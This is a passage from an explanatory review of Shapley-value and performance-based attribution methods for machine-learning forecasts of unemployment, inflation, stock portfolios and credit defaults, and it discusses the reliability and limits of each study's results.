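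The advantage also depends on the horizon. One to six months ahead, AR1 did about as well as the machine-learning models, but at 24 months the random forest had an error of 0.62, compared with 0.79 for AR1. Data revisions mattered little. In a test from August 2000 onwards using the figures first available at the time, gradient boosting had an error of 0.62, the same as with revised data, if the one-month delay in publication is ignored.

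### The shapes the models learned

Buckmann and Joseph plotted each predictor's attributions against its values and drew a smooth curve through the points to find the shape of the relation. They used the marginal value function and summarised the background data with 25 representative points.

These plots use out-of-bag predictions so that one model covers the whole period. Each of the 30 copies of the model is trained on a random resample of the months and can then predict the months left out. A copy may be trained on data from 2009 and used to predict 1975, so the curves describe relations over the whole sample, including information that no forecaster had at the time.

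Ridge regression, which can only learn a linear relation, associated higher share prices with lower unemployment a year later. The machine-learning models learned an asymmetric relation, in which a large fall in share prices raises the unemployment forecast much more than a large rise lowers it.

All four machine-learning models learned an inverted-U relationship between past changes in unemployment and the forecast. A very large rise in unemployment over the past year produces a lower forecast than a moderate rise. The relationship with business loans is U-shaped, so both very weak and very strong loan growth raise the forecast. Ridge regression is linear and cannot fit either curve, so it made little use of these two predictors. Past unemployment had a Shapley share of 3 per cent in ridge regression and 17.5 per cent in gradient boosting.

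The four models differed somewhat in which predictors mattered most, but their curves for the five most important ones were very similar. The authors take this as a sign that the shapes are meaningful. The similarity makes it unlikely that a shape is a quirk of one algorithm. But all four models learned from the same months, which include only eight US recessions, so a coincidence in those months could appear in all four. The agreement also broke down when the authors used 97 predictors instead of a short list.

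Comparing training periods exposed a weakness of ridge regression, the linear model. When it was trained on data up to 2000 or 2008, past unemployment played almost no role in its forecasts. When the data included the financial crisis, it learned that rising unemployment predicts further rises. The authors attribute this to the 23 consecutive months from May 2008 in which unemployment was at least a percentage point higher than a year earlier. Gradient boosting learned an inverted U in all three training periods, and only the size of the effect grew after the crisis. Forecast errors alone would show that ridge regression did badly after 2008, but not that it had generalized from a single long slump.

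### A recession effect that nobody programmed

The falling side of the inverted U consists largely of recession months, although the model had no recession indicator. Buckmann and Joseph added one to examine this, and separated its interaction with past unemployment from the effect of each predictor alone.

Ordinary Shapley values cannot show an interaction separately, because they divide it among the predictors involved. The authors therefore used the Shapley–Taylor index, a variant that gives interactions their own terms. In the earlier inflation example, the Shapley values were 1.4 points for energy prices and 0.8 for the labour market. The Shapley–Taylor index gives 1.0 to energy prices alone, 0.4 to the labour market alone and 0.8 to their interaction, so the total is still 2.2. In the unemployment model, the authors treated all the remaining predictors as a single player to shorten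 the calculation.

The interaction was strong. In a recession, a large past rise in unemployment lowers the forecast by much more than in normal times. Removing the interaction did not eliminate the inverted U.

Although the recession indicator had large attributions, adding it barely improved the forecasts. The error of gradient boosting fell from 0.559 to 0.554. The authors conclude that the original model had already learned to recognise recessions from the other series and treat them differently. The decomposition thus revealed a regime change that an economist would have to specify in advance in a conventional model.

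### From the analyst's desk to the policymaker's

Buckmann and Joseph marked most of their charts and tables with the audience they suit. Decision-makers might see the Shapley shares of the best model. For gradient boosting, the largest shares were 22 per cent for industrial production, 19 per cent for the S&P 500, and just under 18 per cent each for consumption and past unemployment. Comparisons of curves across models are for analysts, who can use them to find faults. For example, if support vector regression learned nearly straight lines where the other models learned curves, the analyst may have restricted its flexibility too much.

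When the authors compared ten gradient-boosting models that differed only in their random seed, the Shapley shares and the curves hardly changed, but the attributions for individual months could differ substantially. This matters because policymakers often care most about the latest forecast. The authors recommend averaging over several models. The spread across seeds measures how much depends on chance in the fitting procedure, but not how much the attributions would change if the economy had produced a different sixty years of data. The authors also report p-values from a Shapley regression for the predictors as a whole, but these don't give a range for the attribution in any one month.

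With its standard settings, KernelSHAP took about 70 seconds to explain all 359 forecasts of a gradient-boosting model. TreeSHAP took less than two seconds and gave very similar results. Switching TreeSHAP from the marginal to the path-dependent variant did not markedly change the attributions in this application.

### Phillips curves in India and Canada

The Phillips curve relates inflation to slack in the economy. Inflation tends to be higher when unemployment is low or output is above its sustainable level. Economists have long argued about whether the curve is straight, and they can use a flexible model to look for bends without specifying their location in advance.

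Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta (2025), in *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India*, used 93 quarters of data from 2000 to early 2023 and kept the last 24 for testing. Their predictors include past inflation, expected inflation, the output gap (the distance of output from its trend), oil prices, the exchange rate and rainfall, which affects food prices. The random forest they chose to explain had a root mean squared error (which gives extra weight to large misses) of 1.06 one quarter ahead. A random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay where it is, had a lower error of 0.94. Four quarters ahead, the random forest was much more accurate, with an error of 0.89 against the random walk's 1.74.

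In the random forest, expected inflation had the largest attributions, and high expectations raised the forecast by more than low expectations reduced it. A linear regression on the same data relied more on past inflation. It also gave the output gap a negative effect on inflation, contrary to theory, while the random forest learned a positive one. The authors see this as evidence that the nonlinear model recovered a Phillips curve that the linear model missed.

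Two details weaken that reading. First, India has no long, regular survey of inflation expectations, so Pratap and colleagues measure each quarter's expectations with the estimated inflation trend of the following quarter. That trend is estimated from the inflation series, so the most important predictor partly contains the outcome it is meant to explain. Second, the model hardly uses the output gap, even though it may have the right sign for it. The output gap's Shapley share is 0.4 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent for expected inflation and 7.5 per cent for past inflation. These shares are all low because the calculation also counts the average prediction, which takes up 72 per cent.

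The paper also reports that the forecast rises steeply at two thresholds, where expected inflation is about 4.75 and 7.25 per cent. These thresholds come from partial dependence plots, which show the average forecast when the analyst sets one predictor to the same value in every quarter. The authors evaluated the plots at only ten values between the lowest and highest expected inflation in the sample. These values are about 0.7 percentage points apart, so the thresholds cannot be more precise than that. The paper gives significance levels from a Shapley regression for the predictors' overall importance, but no error bands for the curves.

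*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) found a bend in a different place for Canada, using 172 months of unemployment and inflation data from January 2012 to April 2026. The predictors were indicators for the calendar month and the last twelve values of each series. The test period began in September 2020.

As in the other two studies, the ranking of the models changed with the horizon:

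| Root mean squared error | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.486 | 1.783 | 3.320 |
| XGBoost | 0.920 | 1.294 | 0.943 |
| Random forest | 1.123 | 1.315 | 1.069 |

Agyekum computed SHAP values for a one-month forecasting model built with XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting. At that horizon, XGBoost's error was almost twice that of ARIMA, a linear model that forecasts a series from its own past values and past errors. He fitted the XGBoost model to the full sample, where its $R^2$ was 0.999. He didn't explain XGBoost's forecasts at the horizons where it was more accurate than ARIMA.

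Last month's inflation had by far the largest attributions, averaging 0.57 percentage points in absolute value, against about 0.05 for the most important lags of unemployment. This is partly because twelve-month inflation shares eleven of its months with the previous month's figure. The attribution curve for unemployment was nearly flat between 5 and 6.5 per cent, then sloped downwards, reaching −0.25 to −0.30 above about 10 per cent. By contrast, most earlier research had found the Phillips curve steepest when unemployment is low.

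Canadian unemployment exceeded 10 per cent only in the acute phase of the 2020 pandemic. When Agyekum split the sample into periods, the pandemic period had fewer than the eight observations he required to draw a curve. A random forest produced a similar bend, but it relied on the same few months of data. He warns against reading the result as a general feature of the Canadian economy. A conventional test on the same data gives another reason for caution, because it found no evidence, at any lag from one to twelve months, that past unemployment improves a linear forecast of inflation. SHAP values can be plotted as a curve whether or not the predictor passes such a test, and these were presented without intervals, which might have shown how uncertain the steepest part of the curve is.

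### Card payments and inflation in Indonesia

Attributions can also help a central bank judge a new source of data. In *An Interpretable Machine Learning Approach in Predicting Inflation Using Payments System Data*, Badrawani (2025) asked whether records of card payments and bank transfers help to forecast Indonesian inflation, using monthly data from 2015 to 2021. XGBoost had the lowest error over the last 16 months, about 53 per cent below ARIMA's. But with a 12-month test period, ARIMA beat every machine-learning model except XGBoost.

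Debit and cash-machine cards ranked first by average absolute SHAP value, followed by credit cards and the interest rate. Seven of the ten most important predictors were payment variables, while the exchange rate and consumer confidence mattered less than the author had expected. This ranking could help a central bank decide which series to collect and check, and an accuracy comparison would not have produced it.

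In a small sample, a few extreme values can change the shape of a fitted relationship, as Badrawani's results for the interest rate show. Economic theory predicts that a higher rate lowers inflation. The SHAP values mostly sloped downwards, but the line Badrawani fitted through them sloped upwards. When he removed the extreme values, the slope turned negative. Removing outliers is common, and Buckmann and Joseph also limit extreme inputs before they fit their models, but Badrawani did it for the interest rate because the first result contradicted theory. Since dropping a few months reversed the slope, the line can't support a conclusion in either direction. The paper gives no margin of error that would have shown this uncertainty.

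### What raised trend inflation after the pandemic?

Central banks estimate trend inflation, the persistent part of the inflation rate, to tell temporary price rises from lasting ones. In the usual models, the trend follows a random walk, which changes only through unpredictable shocks. These models can show that the trend rose in 2021 but can't explain why.

Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, builds a trend that attributions can explain completely. The author, an economist at the European Central Bank, uses 122 monthly US indicators from 1970 to 2025. A neural network turns each month's indicators into a single number $\tau_t$, and the trend moves a small step towards it:

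$$\pi^*_t=\theta\,\pi^*_{t-1}+(1-\theta)\,\tau_t,\qquad \theta=0.995.$$

The trend has no random shock of its own, so every movement goes back to the indicators. Montes-Galdón sorts these into nine groups, such as employment, housing, and money and credit, and treats each group as one player. A group outside the coalition takes its median values, which is the single-baseline value function. Nine groups have only 512 coalitions, so he can run the network on all of them and get exact Shapley values $\psi_{j,t}$ for each group $j$. Because the trend is a weighted sum of the monthly numbers, linearity carries the attributions over to it. Group $j$'s attribution for the trend, $\Psi_{j,t}$, starts at zero and follows the same rule as the trend itself:

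$$\Psi_{j,t}=\theta\,\Psi_{j,t-1}+(1-\theta)\,\psi_{j,t}.$$

A group that pushes in the same direction for many months builds up a large attribution, while a one-month push adds little and fades slowly.

He estimates a current trend, which fits inflation in the same month, and a forward-looking trend, which best predicts inflation over the next year. He tries two network designs for each trend. The encoder uses one month of data at a time, and the attention network uses a weighted average of recent months, with more weight on those in which the economy looked similar.

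In both designs, employment contributed most to the rise in the current trend between January 2019 and its peak. It accounted for 2.1 of the 5.1 percentage points in the encoder and 2.8 of the 5.3 in the attention network. The prices group, which includes oil and commodity prices, contributed at most 0.7 points to the rise in either trend, so neither trend reflected much of the surge in energy prices. Montes-Galdón cautions that the groups are not separate causes, since employment reflects both the supply of and demand for workers.

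The attributions for the forward-looking trend differ between the two networks. The table shows them, in percentage points, for the trend's rise from January 2019 to its peak in March 2021. For two of the groups, it also gives the lowest and highest values among the five networks that make up each estimate.

| Group | Encoder | Attention network |
|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 1.73 (1.29 to 2.42) | 0.81 (0.63 to 0.99) |
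| Money and credit | 0.66 (0.41 to 1.34) | 2.78 (2.55 to 2.96) |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Prices | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Housing and other groups | −0.54 | 0.12 |
| Total rise of the trend | 4.91 | 5.56 |

For the encoder, Shapley values attribute the rise mainly to the recovery of activity and jobs, and for the attention network, mainly to the expansion of money and credit in 2020. About half of the money and credit effect comes from the network's memory, which kept the monetary surge among its inputs for several months. Neither network forecast significantly better than the other, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

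The ranges in the table come from different random starting values and are the paper's only measure of uncertainty for the attributions. Its 80 per cent bands apply to the trend itself. The two networks' ranges for money and credit don't overlap, so someone who had estimated only one network would have seen a fairly narrow range and no sign of the other result. Assuming that the size of inflation surprises stays constant over time also had a large effect, raising money and credit's attribution in the encoder from 0.66 to 1.76. Using the averages for 2010 to 2019 as the baseline instead of the medians changed no attribution by more than 0.52 points.

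Montes-Galdón also re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023 to see what results a central bank would have had at the time, setting aside later revisions to the data. With data up to June 2022, the encoder attributed 5.6 points of the forward-looking trend's rise since January 2019 to employment. With the full sample, it attributed 1.7 points for the same months. In the attention network, the figure fell from 5.0 points to −0.3. A policymaker in mid-2022 would have received an exact decomposition of the model's trend, but later estimates removed most of it. In 2021 the networks had learned that a tight labour market came before rising inflation. Inflation then fell while the labour market stayed tight, and the later estimates gave employment less weight.

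The forecasts were more reliable than the explanation. In early 2021 professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.2 per cent over the next year and the forward-looking trend implied almost 4 per cent, but actual inflation was 7.3 per cent. The professionals were more accurate once inflation began to fall, and over the whole episode a simple autoregression forecast about as well as the neural networks.

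The attributions also showed that employment and money growth both pointed to higher inflation in 2020 and 2021, but together they raised the networks' estimate of the trend by less than the sum of their separate effects. In three of the four main estimates, the trend responded more than proportionally to the large swings in employment, which is consistent with recent theories that the Phillips curve steepens when the labour market is tight.

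### Explaining the risk of an extreme outcome

A central bank may worry more about the chance of very high inflation than about the most likely rate. Shapley values can also explain that chance, because a coalition's payoff can be any number computed from the forecast distribution. The analyst produces a full distribution for each coalition of predictors, calculates the probability that inflation will exceed, say, 5 per cent, and divides the change in this probability among the predictors.

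Shapley values for the risk of an extreme outcome can differ sharply from those for the average forecast. Suppose a model predicts inflation of 3 per cent with a standard deviation of 1, and news of financial stress doubles the standard deviation without moving the mean. If the distribution is normal, the probability of inflation above 5 per cent rises from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent. Financial stress gets an attribution of zero for the average forecast and 13.6 percentage points for the risk of inflation above 5 per cent.

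Schröder found in *Mixing it up* that the recovery of the business cycle and rising commodity prices accounted for most of the increase in inflation risk during the US inflation surge after the pandemic, while monetary policy and credit spreads offset part of it. In Montes-Galdón's model, commodity prices hardly moved the inflation trend. The two findings are compatible because an oil shock can make a year of high inflation more likely without changing the trend.

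Before their unemployment study, Buckmann and Joseph worked with Bluwstein and three other colleagues on *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (2020), which used Shapley values to explain the predicted probability of a financial crisis. In data covering 17 countries from 1870 to 2016, most of the machine-learning models predicted crises better than logistic regression, the standard linear model for probabilities. Judged by their Shapley values, the most important predictors were credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates), both domestically and globally.

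The attributions showed that a flat or inverted yield curve was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast, which a warning score alone would not show. A supervisor who receives a high crisis probability can use the attributions to check whether it comes from domestic lending or from conditions abroad, which call for different responses. As in the unemployment study, the authors used Shapley regressions to test the predictors. Such a test can support the claim that credit growth helps to predict crises in general, but it does not establish how much credit contributed to one country's warning in a given year.

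## Does a variable that moves the forecast also make it more accurate?

A predictor can have the largest Shapley share in a model and still make its forecasts worse. The formula for an attribution uses the fitted model, which learned from past outcomes, along with the predictors' values and the background data, but it doesn't use the outcome being forecast. If someone replaced every inflation outcome in the test period with a random number and left the models and predictors unchanged, each predictor would keep the same Shapley share.

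In the inflation example from the first section, the model forecast 2.0 per cent with no information, 3.0 with energy prices alone, 2.4 with labour-market tightness alone and 4.2 with both. Once the statistics office publishes actual inflation, we can calculate the squared error of each forecast. The Shapley formula can then divide the change in squared error between the two variables, as it divided the change in the forecast. The table does this for three possible outcomes.

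| Actual inflation | Squared error with no predictors | Energy prices add | Labour market adds | Squared error with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.00 × 4 = 4.00 | −2.76 | −1.20 | 0.04 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | +0.04 | +0.40 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | +4.24 | +2.80 | 7.29 |

The attributions are 1.4 points for energy prices and 0.8 for the labour market in every row. If inflation is 4.0 per cent, both predictors reduced the error, and if it is 1.5 per cent, both increased it. At 3.0 per cent, energy prices have the larger attribution but almost no effect on the error. Energy prices alone would have given a perfect forecast, but adding them to the labour-market data pushes the forecast too high, and the two effects on the error nearly cancel.

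### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, does take the outcome into account. The analyst shuffles one predictor's values across the test observations, runs the same model on the shuffled data and records how much the average error rises. If the error doesn't rise, the model's use of that predictor did not make its forecasts more accurate.

Buckmann and Joseph computed both permutation importance and Shapley shares for their unemployment models. The two measures disagree more for out-of-sample forecasts than for the out-of-bag predictions used in their curves. A model that makes an out-of-bag prediction for 2009 can be trained on other months from the same slump, so the relations it learns mostly hold for the month being predicted. A predictor that moves such predictions a lot usually moves them in the right direction. An out-of-sample forecast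 for 2009 comes from a model trained only on earlier decades. If a relation has changed since then, the predictor still moves the forecast as much as before and keeps its Shapley share, but its permutation importance falls.

Permutation importance understates the importance of close substitutes, because it tests each predictor only with all the others present. The importances also don't add up to the model's total gain in accuracy.

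### Dividing the loss instead of the forecast

Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022), in *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, solve both problems by making the out-of-sample loss the payoff of the game. They call a predictor's part of the loss its performance-based Shapley value (PBSV). The method works for any model and any loss function, such as mean squared or mean absolute error.

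A forecaster who tests a model out of sample refits it as new data arrive, so there is a sequence of models to explain. Let $f_t$ be the model fitted on the data available in month $t$, and $W_t$ the set of months in its training sample. For a coalition $S$ of predictors, the forecast made in month $t$ uses that month's values of the predictors in $S$ and averages over the training months for the rest:

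$$\hat y^{\,S}_{t}=\frac{1}{|W_t|}\sum_{s\in W_t} f_t\bigl(x_{S,t},\,x_{\bar S,s}\bigr).$$

This is the marginal value function, with each model's own training sample as background data. Repeating it for every month in the test period gives a whole series of forecasts for the coalition $S$, as if the forecaster had known only those predictors throughout. The payoff is the loss $L$ of that series against the actual outcomes:

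$$v(S)=L\bigl(\{y_{t+h}\},\{\hat y^{\,S}_{t}\}\bigr).$$

The PBSV of a predictor is the average change in $v$ when it joins, over all orders of the predictors. In practice the software draws random orders, and the PBSVs sum exactly to the total change in the loss however few it draws:

$$L_{\text{full}}=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{p}\text{PBSV}_p .$$

A negative PBSV means the predictor reduced the loss. The empty coalition's forecast is each model's average prediction over its training sample, so the comparison is with a forecaster who ignores current conditions.

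The paper's Python package, anatomy, has an example on its PyPI page. The outcome is the sum of three independent predictors plus noise, over 500 days. The first model trains on 100 days, and each later one adds a day, which leaves 400 forecasts. For a linear regression, the root mean squared error is 2.106 with no predictors. The three predictors reduce it by 0.414, 0.386 and 0.371, to 0.935, the error of the actual forecasts.

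After storing the coalition forecasts, the package can apply any function to them. If it applies none, it returns ordinary attributions.

### What an exact sum leaves open

The sum is exact because the differences cancel along each order, so it would be exact even if the predictors were random numbers. It accounts for the loss in one test period and does not show whether a predictor would reduce the loss again in a new one. In the same example, the third predictor raised the linear regression's root mean squared error by 0.317 over the first ten days. Yet it belongs in the true equation, with the same coefficient as the other two predictors, and it reduced the error over all 400 days. The ten-day figure is correct for those ten days, but dropping the predictor because of it would have made later forecasts worse.

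The three predictors are equally important in the data-generating process, but their PBSVs range from −0.371 to −0.414 even over 400 days. The differences come from chance, both in the data and in the predictor orderings the software sampled. Few macroeconomic test periods have 400 observations, and their observations depend on each other much more than those in this example.

A positive PBSV also doesn't mean that the forecaster should have left the predictor out. The calculation keeps the fitted models and fills in average values. A model refitted without the predictor would have given different weights to the others, and LOCO measures that effect. Finally, a PBSV can't be computed until the outcome is known. A central bank forecasting twelve months ahead can compute attributions on the day of the forecast but has to wait a year to learn which predictors helped.

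### In-sample importance against realised accuracy

Borup and colleagues also measure each predictor's importance inside the models with TS-Shapley-VI (time-series Shapley variable importance). It summarises in one number the size of a predictor's ordinary Shapley attributions across the in-sample predictions of every model in the sequence. Their model accordance score compares the ranking of predictors by TS-Shapley-VI with their ranking by PBSV. A high score means that the predictors the models relied on most also improved the forecasts most.

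The software gives a p-value for the score. In a three-predictor example, full agreement has a score of 1 and a p-value of about 0.021. This is close to 1 in 48, the chance that a random ranking matches (1 in 6) and three predictors with random signs all help (1 in 8). The p-value helps assess whether the agreement could be a coincidence, but it does not give a margin of error for any single PBSV.

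*The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* applies its measures to forecasts of US inflation made with a large set of predictors and several machine-learning models. Its first version reported important discrepancies between in-sample importance and PBSV, and used simulations to examine three possible sources: overfitting, structural breaks and changes in the predictors' volatility.

A simple calculation shows how each of these can separate the two measures. Suppose that the predictors are independent with a mean of zero and the model is linear. The model gives one predictor the coefficient $w$, its true coefficient in the test period is $\beta$, and its variance there is $\sigma^2$. Without the predictor, the forecaster misses all of its effect, which adds $\beta^2\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error. With the predictor, only the error in the coefficient remains, which adds $(\beta-w)^2\sigma^2$.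 The difference is the same for every coalition, so it is also the expected PBSV:

$$\text{PBSV}=\bigl[(\beta-w)^2-\beta^2\bigr]\sigma^2=w\,(w-2\beta)\,\sigma^2 .$$

If $\beta$ is positive, the predictor improves the forecast only when $w$ lies between zero and $2\beta$. In-sample importance depends on the size of $w$ and the predictor's volatility in the training data, but not on $\beta$. Permutation importance is $2w\beta\sigma^2$ in this setting. The table compares the three measures for a normally distributed predictor with a standard deviation of 1 in the training sample.

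| Case | $w$ | $\beta$ | $\sigma$ in test period | Average absolute in-sample attribution | PBSV | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable relation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Overfitting | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Structural break | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 |
| Lower volatility | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

In the overfitting case, the model has fitted a coincidence, so the predictor has some importance in sample but adds only noise to the forecasts. After the structural break, the predictor still moves the forecast in the right direction, but the model overstates its effect so much that using the average value would have been more accurate. With lower volatility, the model is right about the relation, but the predictor hardly moves during the test period and so contributes little. Higher volatility would have the opposite effect.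 A PBSV close to zero can therefore mean either that the model is wrong or that the predictor barely moved during the test period, and a forecaster should check which before dropping the predictor.

Permutation importance is positive after the structural break even though the predictor makes the forecasts less accurate. Shuffling replaces the predictor's correct value with a wrong one, which is worse than giving the model no information. A predictor can therefore have positive permutation importance even when fixing it at its average would make the forecasts more accurate.

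### Which predictors make money?

Investors care more about the returns they earn from a forecast than about its squared error. In *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how much each predictor contributes to portfolio performance. For each coalition of predictors, they forecast the returns of all stocks, form the portfolio an investor would have held based on those forecasts, and compute its performance over the whole test period. A predictor's contribution is the change in performance when it joins a coalition, averaged over the orders in which predictors can join.

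Their application covers US stocks from 1973 to 2021. Each month they refit an XGBoost model on 207 firm characteristics, buy the 20% of stocks with the highest predicted returns for the next month, and sell short the 20% with the lowest. The portfolio has an annualized Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility) of 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the stock market.

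When the players are twenty groups of characteristics, four groups account for 0.86 of the 1.33 gain in Sharpe ratio over the market: measures of risk (0.35), earnings (0.20), seasonal patterns in returns (0.16) and momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising (0.15). The sales and ownership groups reduce the Sharpe ratio by 0.04 and 0.06, respectively.

A variable group's contribution depends on the measure of performance. Momentum added 4.5 percentage points to the average annual return, almost as much as risk did, but it also made the portfolio more volatile, so its contribution to the Sharpe ratio was less than half of risk's. The trading-volume group lowered the average return by 0.7 points but reduced volatility enough to raise the Sharpe ratio slightly.

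Each group's Shapley value also depends on what the investor would hold without any predictors. The researcher chooses this baseline, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use the market portfolio, which earned 7.44 per cent a year above the risk-free rate. If the baseline were cash, the average return divided among the twenty groups would be 7.44 points higher. Each group's value would rise by 0.37 points, because the baseline affects only the contribution of the group added first, and each group comes first equally often. One of the two investment groups would then go from −0.06 points to +0.31, with the same forecasts and trades.

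Another way to measure each group's contribution is to switch off one group at a time by setting its characteristics to their midpoint. This was applied to alpha, the part of the average return that exposure to common risk factors cannot explain. Alpha was 19.45 per cent a year under one standard factor model, but the contributions summed to 27.68 per cent. The risk group contributed 7.94 points, compared with 4.34 under the Shapley method, and five groups had the opposite sign. Shuffling the characteristics gave similar results. The sum exceeds alpha for the same reason as in the inflation example, where removing one predictor at a time counted the interaction twice.

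Contributions over five decades hide large changes. The authors split the sample at the end of 2002:

| Contribution to the Sharpe ratio | 1973–2002 | 2003–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Market portfolio (baseline) | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Risk | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Earnings | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Momentum | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Seasonal patterns | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Investment | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| All other groups | 0.63 | −0.06 |
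| Whole portfolio | 2.38 | 0.95 |

An investor who ran this decomposition at the end of 2002 would have found that risk and momentum together contributed 0.87 of a total gain of 2.08. Over the next nineteen years, their combined contribution was −0.04. The authors suggest that investors may have learned about the patterns from academic studies and traded them away, which would partly explain the decline. If so, reporting a large contribution can help to eliminate it by showing other investors which patterns to trade.

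Goulet Coulombe and colleagues propose using the method in real time to drop predictors that have hurt performance over the previous sixty months. That rule works only if contributions persist, but in their own five-year windows, the contributions of several groups, including profitability and earnings forecasts, switch back and forth between positive and negative.

The paper reports high t-statistics for the portfolio's alphas (9.82 for the full period and 3.93 for the years after 2002, under the same factor model) but none for the contributions. If monthly returns were independent and normal, a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 over the nineteen later years would have a standard error of roughly 0.23, which is more than the portfolio's whole gain of 0.18 over the market. A single group's contribution may have a smaller standard error, because it compares portfolios that hold many of the same stocks,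 but the table doesn't rule out chance as the explanation for a contribution of 0.04 or −0.08.

The authors calculated the Shapley values using 50 random orders of the characteristics and their reverses, and filled in missing characteristics from a tenth of the training data. This took about 176 trillion model runs. To check the error from random sampling, they repeated the calculation with new orders and a hundredth of the training data. The results were similar, so this error is probably small.

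### Credit scores

Banks have a similar problem with models that predict which borrowers will default. In *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022, later published in *Management Science*), Hué, Hurlin and colleagues divide a model's performance among its predictors with a method they call XPER (explainable performance). Their main measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

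Like the PBSV, XPER keeps the fitted model and fills in the missing predictors from their overall distribution. Hué and colleagues object to refitting the model for each coalition because a model without some of its predictors is misspecified, and its errors would distort the contributions of the remaining predictors. But the PBSV averages the forecasts over the filled-in values and then computes the loss of that average, while XPER computes the performance for each filled-in value and then averages the performance. XPER's benchmark is therefore the performance the same model would have if the outcome were unrelated to every predictor.

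The order of averaging changes the results. In the linear calculation above, XPER credits each predictor with reducing the mean squared error by $2w\beta\sigma^2$, the same as permutation importance. The overfitted predictor therefore gets zero under XPER, while its PBSV shows a loss of 0.09. XPER includes this harm in the benchmark instead of attributing it to any predictor. A bank can use either method to find which predictors connect its scores to actual defaults, but the PBSV is better for finding predictors that only add noise.

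Hué and colleagues applied XPER to a model of defaults on car loans from an international bank. A few predictors explained a large part of the AUC, and the predictors that contributed most to performance did not always have the largest SHAP values. XPER values also show whether a predictor helped or hurt the model's performance for each borrower. Hué and colleagues grouped borrowers with similar XPER values and fitted a separate model to each group. These models predicted defaults much better than a single model for all borrowers. This is some evidence that the contributions reflect lasting differences between borrowers, because groups based on pure noise would not have improved the predictions.

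The paper also defines an XPER value from a test sample as an estimate of a predictor's contribution to the trained model's performance among all borrowers of the same kind. It holds the model fixed and assumes that performance in the test sample approaches performance in that population as the sample grows. That population is easy to imagine for a bank with thousands of similar loans, but for a central bank with one history of inflation, it exists only if the future resembles the test period. A later section covers the literature on inference about such population quantities.

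### When do individual prices help to forecast inflation?

In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a set of predictors that improves forecasts only some of the time. They use the individual price quotes behind the UK consumer price index from 1996 to 2024. They summarise each month's price changes in eleven spending categories, because individual products enter and leave the data. The summaries include the share of prices that did not change and the spread of the changes that did occur. An XGBoost model then forecasts inflation from one to 24 months ahead.

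Before 2020, a simple model that uses only past inflation was more accurate than the microdata forecast at every horizon. After 2020, the microdata forecast was more accurate at almost every horizon, with the largest gains at long ones. The average gain over the whole sample would depend heavily on how many calm years the sample included.

A combined forecast used the microdata forecast, the simple one and a forecast from macroeconomic series, with an algorithm that moves weight towards whichever has done well recently. It did about as well as the simple model before 2020 and had a lower mean absolute error than that model at all 24 horizons afterwards. The weight on the microdata forecast peaked in 2023.

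To find which features of the price data produced the gains, they computed Shapley values for groups of features that correspond to parts of economic theories of price setting. After 2020, the positive contributions came from the centre and tails of the distribution of price changes and from indicators for the calendar month. Features that describe how many firms changed their prices contributed essentially nothing. In some theories, the number of firms changing prices is important when shocks are large, so attributing accuracy to features can bear on an economic debate. Attributing the forecast itself cannot do this in the same way, because ordinary Shapley values would have made those features look important if they had moved the forecasts a lot without improving them.

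Chen, Gao and colleagues also provide a test of whether the microdata forecast beat its rivals at any date or horizon. Comparing average errors over the full sample could miss a gain that lasted only a few years, but a researcher who picks out the best few years afterwards will find some in which even a useless forecast did well. Their scan test computes the difference in accumulated losses for every candidate period and horizon, scales these differences, and compares the largest with the largest that chance would produce, which they obtain by simulation. The null hypothesis is that the rival forecast was at least as accurate at every date and horizon.

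The test supported including the microdata forecast in the combination. A stricter test compared the average performance of the combination with microdata to that of a combination of the other two forecasts, and found a significant gain after 2020 but not before. These tests support the claim that price microdata improved inflation forecasts after 2020, but because they apply to whole forecasts, they don't test whether the tails of the distribution contributed more than its centre. The evidence that the same features would help in the next inflation surge comes from only one surge, the one after 2020.

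## Is a Shapley attribution optimal for any statistical purpose?

A forecaster can use Shapley's formula to divide either a forecast or its loss among the predictors. In both cases, she uses it because no other formula meets Shapley's requirements. This makes the division unique, but uniqueness does not make it optimal. To prove that a method is optimal, statisticians specify a target, a measure of error and a set of competing methods, and show that the method has the smallest error in that set. The Gauss–Markov theorem is the standard example. It covers linear regressions whose errors average zero whatever the predictors' values, all have the same variance, and are uncorrelated with each other. Under these conditions, least squares gives the coefficient estimates with the smallest variance among all unbiased estimates that are weighted sums of the observed outcomes.

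Shapley's theorem doesn't involve a target to estimate, an error or a sample. A statistician can look for the most precise estimator of a Shapley value, but finding one wouldn't show that the Shapley value is the right target for the forecaster's purpose.

### What Shapley values minimise

Shapley values do minimise one quantity. KernelSHAP relies on the fact that they are the additive formula closest to the coalition payoffs, by a weighted sum of squares, among all formulas that add up to the full payoff. In the inflation example, the payoffs were 1.0 for energy prices alone, 0.4 for the labour market alone and 2.2 for both. The Shapley values $\phi_E$ and $\phi_L$ minimise

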